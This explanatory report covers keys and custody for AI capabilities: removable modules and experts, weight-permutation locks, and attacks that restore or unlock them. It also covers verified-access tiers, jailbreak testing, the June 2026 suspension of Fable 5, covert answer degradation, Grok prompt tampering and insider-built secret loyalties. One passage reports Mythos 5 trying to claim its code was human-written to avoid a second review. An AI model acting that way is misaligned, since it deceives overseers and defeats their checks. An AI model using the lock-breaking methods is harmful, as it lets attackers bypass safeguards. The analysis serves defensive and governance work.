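| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics look high because a story about aliens shares most of its language with other stories. Even the filtered model, which had never seen an alien story, scored 0.78 on average. Fine-tuning raised the ratios of the GRAM and filtered models by 0.09 each, but restored the MaxEnt model almost completely.

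Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, and GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. They did only one run each at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and the 5-billion model scored oddly high on the subject it kept, which they attribute to a change in their training procedure. Larger models were also harder to restore by fine-tuning, but the attack used the same half a million tokens at every size, so it became weaker relative to the model. Roland and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on much more data would partly restore even filtered models.

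GRAM has a clear advantage over filtering when labels are missing, as they would be in any very large collection of text. The researchers tested this on a 400-million-parameter model by removing half of the labels. Filtering then left unlabeled virology papers in the general text, and the model learned from them. The filtered model's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.85, while GRAM's was 0.60. On general text, GRAM did slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

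The likely reason is that once the virology module has learned from labeled papers, it handles similar text better than the core does, so unlabeled papers mostly adjust the module too. Shilov and colleagues found direct signs of this in a model meant to lose its Spanish, where unlabeled Spanish text mainly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish. After 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish, the rest of the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 1 million.

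Modules have limits that more careful labeling won't fix. Some harmful capabilities overlap so much with useful ones that no method could separate them. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text and did not test what happens when a developer then trains such a model to follow instructions.

An outsider may also be able to build a replacement module. In one comparison, Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, then added a LoRA adapter for each restricted subject. The adapters worked about as well as the GRAM modules when only one was active at a time. The virology text came from a public repository of scientific papers, and its 40 million tokens were about 0.25% of the whole model's training data. Anyone who downloads the core model and the same papers could train an adapter the same way. A missing module is a serious obstacle to someone without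 the data or skill to train one, but a much smaller obstacle to a well-equipped group. As with adapters, the protection is strongest when the training data is hard to get.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

SGTM and GRAM require training a model from the beginning, so a developer cannot apply them to a model it has already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for existing models called REX, for Relocating into Removable Experts.

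REX works on *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer has many separate feed-forward parts, called experts. A small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models in the study, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on. REX has four stages:

1. The developer runs hazardous and general text through the model and counts how often the router picks each expert. In every layer, the software copies the eight experts that hazardous text uses most compared with general text. It also turns down the strength of the originals.
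2. Further training moves the knowledge. Hazardous text adjusts only the new experts, and general text adjusts only the old ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. The developer takes out the new experts and uses a light round of RMU, the unlearning method that SGTM outlasted, to clean up what remains.
4. The developer puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the complete model to follow instructions, and takes them out again before publishing.

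The set of new experts is the key. If eight experts are added to every 256, the key is about 3% of the model, or very roughly 2 gigabytes for Qwen3.5.

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
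| REX, new experts removed | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| REX, new experts put back | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then removed | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| REX, fine-tuned after removing the new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

The researchers fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, after removing the life-science portions. The Qwen3.5 model treated with RMU, the best of the nine competing methods on this test, still went from 44.1% to 78.3%. The fine-tuning hadn't retaught it biology, so RMU had clearly only suppressed what it knew.

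REX rose from 32.4% to 42.8% under the same training, a much better result, but this figure applies to a developer who fine-tunes the complete model and then removes the new experts. Any biology knowledge that comes back during training tends to end up in those experts and is removed with them. Someone who downloads the published model doesn't have those experts. The closest test of that situation is fine-tuning after the removal, which brought the score to 63.0% and undid about 60% of the original drop.

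Another of the tests probably explains this. After the experts were removed but before the clean-up with RMU, Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% and Intern-S2 scored 64.3%, almost exactly the scores they returned to after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the clean-up, which had only suppressed knowledge, but not the removal of the experts. Gemma 4 fits this pattern less well, since it scored 70.2% before the clean-up and returned only to 55.7%.

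Putting the experts back worked very well on Qwen3.5 but less well on Intern-S2, where the score reached only 61.9% because the clean-up had also damaged knowledge outside the new experts. Fine-tuning the complete model afterward raised the score to 78.6%. REX also lowered the public version of Qwen3.5's score on a general knowledge test by about 5 points, and over half of that loss was in biology and health subjects.

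### A secret arrangement of public weights

With modules and removable experts, the developer withholds part of the model. With Tiered Language Models, which El Feghali and colleagues introduced in June 2026, the developer instead publishes every weight but keeps secret how to rearrange about 5% of them.

The key is a list of swaps that change the positions of the model's weights but not their values. One entry might swap a feed-forward unit in layer 3 with one in layer 17, along with the weights that connect each unit to the rest of its layer. Other entries swap attention heads.

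A key that rearranges part of a model can't be added once the model is finished. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly rearranged 5% of Qwen3-8B, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The model has to learn both the original and the rearranged versions from the start, in two stages.

In the first stage, the model trains on general text in both arrangements. Training updates the movable 5% of the weights only in the secret arrangement, but it updates the other 95% in both. The model therefore comes to rely on that 95% when it runs in the public arrangement, without the key.

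In the second stage, the developer freezes the 95% and trains the movable weights on private data in the secret arrangement. Training also penalizes any drift in the public model's predictions from what they were before.

The method requires modestly more computation. The secret arrangement needs to be trained only once every 20 steps, which adds about 5%. The public model also needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary model.

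El Feghali and colleagues tested the method on a new language, on following instructions and on memorizing facts. In the instruction test, the 650-million-parameter model won more than 85% of its comparisons when it had the key and about 15% when it didn't.

For a model with 180 million parameters, the key takes up 5.85 KiB, compared with 3 MiB for a LoRA adapter of similar effect. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the key would take up 266 KiB and the adapter 1.9 GiB. Even the 5.85 KiB key is about 48,000 bits long, while a strong file-encryption key is 256 bits, so nobody is going to find the model's key by trying every possibility.

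### Attacks on the secret arrangement

The main security test used 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The 180-million-parameter model recalled every fact with the key and none without it. El Feghali and colleagues then simulated an attacker who has half of the biographies but no key. They fine-tuned the public model on those 200 biographies, and it soon recalled them perfectly, but it got none of the other 200 right, even after 100 passes through the data. A model that had never seen any of the biographies did exactly as well.

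This is good evidence that the lock protects isolated facts, but much weaker evidence that it protects skills. One person's biography doesn't help anyone work out a stranger's salary, but someone who learns from half of a Spanish library can read most of the other half. An attacker with enough Spanish text could therefore teach the public model Spanish without opening the lock, and the same is probably true of much of virology.

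A partial key did not help either unless it was nearly complete. The researchers applied random portions of the list, with 100 tries at each size, and accuracy stayed near zero until the portion exceeded 90%, then rose steeply. A thief with half the list would therefore gain almost nothing, but one with 95% may be able to find the remaining swaps by guessing them one at a time and checking whether each improves accuracy.

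A cleverer search might still succeed. Testing the size of the weights already gives a rough idea of which ones are movable, though not where they go. The secret arrangement also has to handle ordinary English well, so an attacker might try swaps and keep the ones that do the least damage to ordinary text. El Feghali and colleagues did not test this kind of structured search, and they offer no cryptographic proof that the lock is secure. Their largest model had 650 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Qwen3-8B. For now, the method is a promising experiment, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it to lock a dangerous capability.

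### Passwords and key-gated adapters

A password in the prompt is a simpler but weaker lock. El Feghali and colleagues report that researchers who tested such locks in 2024 could undo them by fine-tuning on a few examples. The locks had only suppressed the capability, as most unlearning does.

Passwords are more useful when the attacker can't reach the weights. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) describe LOCKET, a system for organizations that fine-tune a model on private data. It uses one LoRA adapter trained on the original records and another trained on a version with the names and addresses masked. A user with the right key gets the first adapter, and everyone else gets the second.

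The key is a special token at the start of the request. A small program, the gate, reads the model's activations at that position and selects the adapter. Models like these process text from left to right, so nothing later in the request can affect those activations. A user without the key therefore can't open the gate by rewording the prompt. In the tests, the gate selected the right adapter every time and added less than 4% to the response time.

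All of this depends on the server, because someone who stole the adapter for the original records could load it without going through the gate. In *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, Khan (2025) acknowledges the same weakness in a related design. The software scrambles the model's last activations unless the request comes with the right key for general, coding or mathematical work. In very small tests, with 20 items per benchmark, the keys mostly unlocked only what they were supposed to. Khan claims that the method provides practical access control but not cryptographic secrecy, and assumes that nobody can remove the scrambling step from the software, which anyone running it on a home computer could do.

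### Withdrawing a leaked key

Suppose a laboratory has a legitimate key to a Tiered Language Model, and that key, a list of swaps, appears on a public forum. Anyone can then use the list to unlock any copy that people have already downloaded. They don't need to contact the developer, so the developer can't refuse them.

The developer also can't cancel one user's key and leave the others working. All users with the same level of access have the same key, because the weights contain only one secret arrangement for that level. For the same reason, the developer can't tell from a leaked key who leaked it.

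Publishing a new version with a new key requires a new secret arrangement, which the model has to learn from the beginning of its training. That took three and a half days on eight powerful chips for the 650-million-parameter model, and it would be very expensive for a large one. Listing the units of each layer in a different order would not be enough. It would make the old list of swaps wrong for the new file without affecting what the model does, but anyone with the old file could match the units by comparing their weights and then translate the list. The old version would also still be in circulation.

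A developer can limit the damage from a leaked key by using several keys. El Feghali and colleagues trained a model with three, which unlocked German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. A second-level user needs the first two keys, and a third-level user needs all three. If a first-level user leaks their key, the higher levels stay locked, but if a top-level user leaks all three, everything opens. Splitting each key among several people would make a leak less likely, but it would not help once a key had leaked.

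Unlearning deltas, modules and removable experts have the same problem when the rest of the model is public. They are bigger files, but even 100 megabytes or 2 gigabytes is fairly easy to copy.

The developer keeps control over access if the file never leaves its server. It could publish the core of a GRAM model and run the virology module on its own server for users it has vetted. Those users would send in questions and get answers without ever having a copy of the module. The developer could cut off one user by rejecting that user's login, or everyone by switching the module off.

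In LOCKET, someone who steals a password can use the private adapter until the organization notices. The organization then replaces the password and briefly retrains the gate so that the stolen one stops working, without changing the model or the adapters.

The drawback is that users have to depend on the developer's server. A hospital or laboratory may not want to send confidential material to an outside server, and it loses the capability if the developer goes out of business or decides to withdraw it. One of the main attractions of a key for published weights is that users can run the full model privately, without interference, but this also means that nobody can revoke their access.

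Withdrawing access also affects only future use. An authorized user may have spent months collecting the model's answers and could train another model on them. Khan does not claim that a lock can prevent this, and suggests limits on each user's number of requests, hidden watermarks in the output, and rules about use.

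## When the developer keeps the keys

If a key has never left the developer's servers, the developer can revoke it by deleting one file or blocking one login. This is the main reason to leave keys with the company that trained the model. The company has one place to secure and one log to watch, and it can correct a mistake for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o.

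Keeping the keys with the developer also avoids adding another holder, since the developer already has the weights and any unlocking key. If a hospital or regulator gets a copy, the key can leak from one more place, and the developer can still misuse its own copy.

The drawback is that everyone else then depends on one company's judgment, security and staff, and on the government that the company has to obey.

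### Matching content to users

A request for help finding a flaw in a program can read the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from someone planning to break in. A developer that sees only the text has to help both or refuse both. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking who is asking. The developer would sort sensitive content into categories and decide how much verification each one requires. For example, anyone might get answers about ordinary biology, while only staff at an approved laboratory could get help with modifying a dangerous virus.

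The categories need to be narrow, so that someone approved for virology doesn't also get help with hacking. Capability modules would suit this scheme, because the developer could switch on a different set for each user. But verification has limits, because someone can steal an approved account, an approved person can have bad intentions, and a capable researcher who works alone may have no institution to vouch for them.

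### One model with two sets of rules

On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend important software. The two models have the same weights, but Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos 5 had the safeguards lifted in some areas. It also planned a version for vetted biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, which is very close to choosing which categories of content to allow for which users.

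The switch between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a set of classifiers, not a key such as a steering vector or an adapter. The case therefore shows what can happen when one company decides who gets a capability, but not how well any kind of key works.

The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation, the practice of collecting a model's answers to train another model. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), businesses that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal and a reason by default, but can choose to have flagged requests rerouted. In early data, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

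The safeguards were hard to get past. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a program that paid for successful attacks, and none found a universal *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one eventually, so it also relies on detecting and stopping attacks.

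An attack spread over many innocent-looking requests may be visible only in a record of those requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic that reaches it through other companies' cloud services. It promises not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. But a law firm or hospital that uses the model has to let the developer store its confidential requests for a month.

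Keeping the keys in one place means there is only one place to secure, but it also gives thieves a single target. Anthropic concedes that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The classifiers would not restrict a thief who ran the weights elsewhere.

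### Three tiers of verified access

Anthropic later set up a more systematic way to apply. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers introduced in October 2026, which cover newer models such as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
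|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

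An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the upper two tiers, it must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. A security firm applying for Red Team Access needs outside evidence of its work, such as recent public credit for discovering a flaw. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

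Approved customers can use the capability, and larger organizations can choose which of their employees have it. They can't pass it on freely. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic will consider only services in which the clients can't direct the model or see its raw output. Some activities, such as extortion and election interference, are prohibited in every tier.

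Anthropic keeps the remaining powers. It requires customers to let it retain their data, with some exemptions. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides those applications too.

Anthropic may reject some applicants for reasons unrelated to their conduct. It considers the risk that someone could compel an organization to give up its access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

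### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's program is similar but works partly through training. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access the company offered in May and compares them on one known flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for it. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes a working exploit and provides a vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group under stricter checks, will run the exploit against a live target.

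Classifiers refuse verified defenders on the middle level less often, so that level resembles Anthropic's approach. Using GPT-5.5-Cyber is closer to having a key. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. If it began as a copy of GPT-5.5, a file of the differences between their weights would turn one into the other. OpenAI keeps both models on its servers, so no customer has such a file.

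OpenAI has since let some customers extend their access to others. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that vetted security companies could build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into the products they sell. This protects more people, but OpenAI then depends on those companies to notice misuse by customers it has never checked.

OpenAI has been more restrictive with its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, which was the first to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI blocked the model from creating exploits at launch, even for trusted users, who would get more advanced functions later.

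### Professionals who get blocked

These restrictions hindered many defenders. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to her field, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models, so the problem extended beyond Anthropic.

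In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says its classifiers deliberately block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The company made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak then tends to unlock only something in the band, such as routine debugging, rather than the dangerous abilities beyond it. Anthropic promised to narrow the band over time.

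The explanation is reasonable, but under developer custody a false alarm mostly hurts the blocked professional, while the developer takes much of the blame if an attacker gets through. Verified access helps those who qualify, although Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into some blocks.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Three days after launching two new models, Anthropic lost control over who could use them. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, it received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which required a license to export the models or transfer them within the United States. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to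 get Anthropic to pause the release. *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government acted because of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic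 later tested other models and found that much weaker ones could identify the same flaws.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and said the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw "any factual basis for this action", according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

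On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of approved US organizations. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for several more days. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of users more than they trusted the classifiers.

The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers the administration had approved. It had agreed to this at the government's request but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was choosing customers company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

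The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still open only to approved US organizations, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Users got a stricter model because of a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, had exposed nothing dangerous.

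A developer's custody therefore lasts only as long as its government allows. The government only had to send a letter to the company that had the weights and the classifiers. A hospital in Canada could do everything Anthropic asked and still lose access overnight. The government could not have cut off access to an open model this way, because people would already have copies. The ability to cut off access is an advantage of developer custody if a model is dangerous, and a weakness if officials are mistaken or acting for political reasons.

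Anthropic does not object to such a power in principle. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process. After the dispute, it promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

Better identity checks could make the next order less disruptive. A company that knew its users' nationalities could have cut off only the people the order named. But the same records would also make it easier for a government to demand that the company exclude a particular group.

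### Hidden limits on Fable 5

The launch of Fable 5 also showed how a developer could use real keys against its own users. The first version of the system card described another safeguard, aimed at people doing work involved in building leading AI models, such as designing systems to train them. When they asked for help with this work, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers less effective without telling them, rather than have the model refuse or hand the request to Opus 4.8. It would do this by changing the prompt, applying steering vectors or using a family of fine-tuning methods that includes LoRA adapters. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, copied the passage before Anthropic replaced it.

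Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It worried about speeding up other developers that might lack comparable safeguards, and its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. Hiding the limit would also have made it harder to evade, since a person who sees no refusal has no reason to rephrase the question.

Researchers were furious. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, one of the critics quoted in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. Within about a day, the company apologized and said it would make the limit visible. These requests now go to Opus 4.8 or are openly refused, like the others.

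A visible refusal wastes some of a user's time, but a secretly weakened answer can lead them to build on bad work. Users learned about this limit only because Anthropic disclosed it in a 319-page document. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organization Forethought, points out that a company could do the same thing without disclosing it, and could target one political party or even one person. A government could also pressure a company that had built the means to do this. Forethought suggests that developers pledge not to make such hidden changes and publish standards for the whole system, including whatever they add to the model after training.

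### The unauthorized changes to Grok

Hidden changes can also come from a single employee. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

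In the early hours of May 14, someone changed Grok's system prompt again. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorized and admitted that it had bypassed the company's review process, but did not name the person who made it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

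A system prompt isn't a key either, but an employee with access to a steering vector or an adapter could make a similar change that would be harder to catch. Users discovered the February change because Grok could repeat its instructions. A steering vector has no wording for a model to repeat, so publishing the prompts would not reveal one. The May change was also clumsy and put the same topic into unrelated conversations. A vector that made a model slightly more favorable to one company could go unnoticed for much longer.

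A company's internal review helps only against people who act without the company's approval. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks for about 16 hours. xAI blamed a change to the code that supplied Grok's instructions, but did not call the change unauthorized.

### Insiders and internal use

The worst case is an employee or executive who builds a lasting loyalty into a model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes models that appear to serve everyone while secretly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. If such a model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. No one has shown that this has happened in a released model. But the Grok incidents make it believable that an insider could build in such a loyalty, because they show that one person could alter a product used by millions without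 the company's consent.

A common defense is to require two people to approve any sensitive change. Anthropic wrote in *Frontier model security* that it was introducing such controls. The rule can't stop two people working together, or a chief executive whom nobody dares to refuse. It also has to cover AI systems that write code. While using Mythos 5 internally, Anthropic found a case in which the model tried to claim that its code came from a human, to avoid a second review.

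Outside rules place only weak limits on a developer that keeps the keys. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) warns that companies can use their most advanced systems internally with very little outside scrutiny. The US executive order of June 2, 2026, set up voluntary testing before public release. California requires the largest developers to submit summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives state officials some information but leaves the assessment to the companies.

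Developers' documents only partly address the problem. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say on safety. Under the constitution, Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or that an employee is training it without authorization. This instruction is sensible, but it works only if Claude detects the theft or unauthorized training, and an insider who can retrain or steer the model may be able to weaken the instruction too.

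The constitution also asks Claude to be open about any way it is failing to help. The hidden limits on Fable 5 conflicted with that, and they came through the company's official process. A developer's promise about how it trains its model is therefore not enough unless it also covers what the developer does to the model afterward. How outsiders could detect an undisclosed change is a separate problem.

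### How much time closed custody buys

A developer's control over its own model prevents misuse only until an attacker can get the same capability elsewhere. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that estimate holds for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out on June 9, open models should match their hacking abilities between early December 2026 and early January 2027.

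The gap looks smaller on general tests. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's figure is the better guide to hacking, because a model can do well on general tests and still be poor at finding flaws in software.

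Both estimates are averages, and some tasks have no gap. Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in the same Chinese series, was among the models that found the flaws in Amazon's report, so taking Fable 5 offline gained no time on that task.

A six-month lead can still be valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Those with access to Mythos 5 lost two weeks of that time in June, about 7% of a six-and-a-half-month lead, although they could still use an earlier version, Mythos Preview. False refusals and slow applications use up more of the lead. In October, Anthropic warned that reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

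The lead could also end early if a thief stole the weights or a competitor trained an open model on a closed one's answers. Fable 5 has a classifier for the second risk, known as distillation. The lead may last longer for a capability that depends on scarce data, such as unpublished laboratory results.

Once open models catch up, a developer can still protect its own customers from a leaked key or a careless edit and correct its model for all of them at once. But refusing to give a stranger a virology module or an exploit no longer achieves much if the stranger can download an equally capable model.

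## When users and deployers hold the keys

Someone who downloads an open model can steer it, train an adapter for it or edit a fact stored in it without asking its developer, who will probably never know. Most businesses have less freedom, because they customize models on another company's servers and can do only what that company's terms allow.

### Arrangements in use

Open weights give the user the most control. In July 2026, Thinking Machines, an American company run by Mira Murati, put the full weights of its model Inkling on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A user who runs Inkling on a private computer has all five powers over any key they make for it. The remaining limits are legal. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits uses such as fraud and cyberweapons, as well as disabling the model's safeguards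 for such purposes. The company can change these rules at any time, but it can't see what happens on a private computer or take the weights back.

Fine-tuning services usually keep the customer's tuned model on their own platforms. In a 2024 white paper, Google Cloud promised customers sole use of their adapters, the ability to delete them at any time, and control over the cryptographic keys that encrypt them in storage. But Google still runs the model. *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a 2026 Google tutorial, shows customers how to train a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash and then send requests to it on Google's platform. OpenAI and Microsoft have similar arrangements. The customer can build the model into a product for other people but can't move it to another host.

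Thinking Machines also sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, that lets customers download the weights they train. The company's *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to do this and how to turn the weights into either a separate adapter or a complete merged model. Customers can also publish the weights to other Tinker users, unpublish them, give them an expiry date or delete them, but none of these controls affects copies outside the service.

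Tinker customers would be wise to download their files early. Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026), the company may monitor how customers use Tinker and may suspend or end their access without notice. When a contract ends normally, the company will try to keep the customer's files available for 30 days, but it makes no such promise to customers it removes for breaking the rules.

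Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, offered a lighter kind of control called feature steering. It used a second network to separate a model's activations into *features*, patterns that correspond to traits such as conciseness. Customers could turn a feature up or down. In its 2024 post *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, Goodfire suggested that customers give their own users sliders. Goodfire announced in a February 2026 update to the post that it had retired the demonstration interface and the connection for customers' software.

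| Arrangement | Use | Authorize others | Copy | Withdraw | See the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the user's computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only copies the user still controls | All of it |
| Service that keeps the adapter | Until the provider retires the base model | Through the customer's own product | No | Yes, but so can the provider | The customer's own requests |
| Service with downloads (Tinker) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only copies the customer still controls | All use on the customer's own machines |
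| Hosted feature steering | While the service lasts | Through the customer's own product | The settings only | By resetting the feature | The customer's own requests |

### The case for user control

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to anyone. With a hosted model, it has to rely on the provider's promises. Thinking Machines promises not to train on its customers' material but reserves the right to have people review it, and Anthropic keeps requests to its strongest models for 30 days. Even if such promises are sincere, a thief can still steal whatever the company has stored, and a court can order the company to hand it over.

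Users who have their own copy of a model can also keep using it after its maker stops offering it. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It barred new organizations in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start training jobs from January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI will shut down the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that customers used as a base for fine-tuning, along with every model they made from them. It gave three months' notice of the shutdown and recommends a newer model as a replacement.

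Some customers can't simply switch to a newer model. One wrote in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that they create characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 because prompts and reference documents don't produce a consistent personality. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026. The version of GPT-4o that customers could fine-tune had no shutdown date then, according to a reply in *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, another thread on the forum. By October OpenAI had set one. If these customers had built on an open model, they could run it for as long as they had a suitable computer.

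A developer also can't choose defaults that suit everyone. An addiction clinic needs frank answers about drugs that a primary school doesn't want. A large company may never take an interest in a language with 50,000 speakers, but those speakers could train an adapter themselves. For tone and format, a prompt often works as well as a steering vector, so the argument for letting users and deployers alter a model is strongest for changes that prompts can't make, such as teaching it a language with few speakers.

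Independent researchers need access to a model's internals to find problems that its developer has missed or would rather not publish. The studies of accidental safety loss described below provide the best evidence against unrestricted user control, but the researchers needed that control to run them. All of the studies used open models, because outsiders can't add a vector to a closed model's activations.

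User control also limits what any one company can do. A developer can change what millions of people read by adding one vector to a model it hosts, as Anthropic planned to do for some users of Fable 5, but it can't do this to a copy on someone else's computer. Users who run their own copies are still only partly independent of the developer, because it chose the training data and most of the model's habits.

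### Who should choose the target

People who control their own models will steer them in different directions. Miehling and colleagues note that many researchers consider this a reasonable way to serve people with different values, but that it is still unclear how to specify the steering target or who should do it.

Letting people choose their own settings works well when those settings affect only them. It works less well for a deployer, whose settings affect customers who also use the model but want different things from it. One of Goodfire's examples was a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when it detects that a customer is angry. If a shop chooses that setting, polite customers pay more without knowing why.

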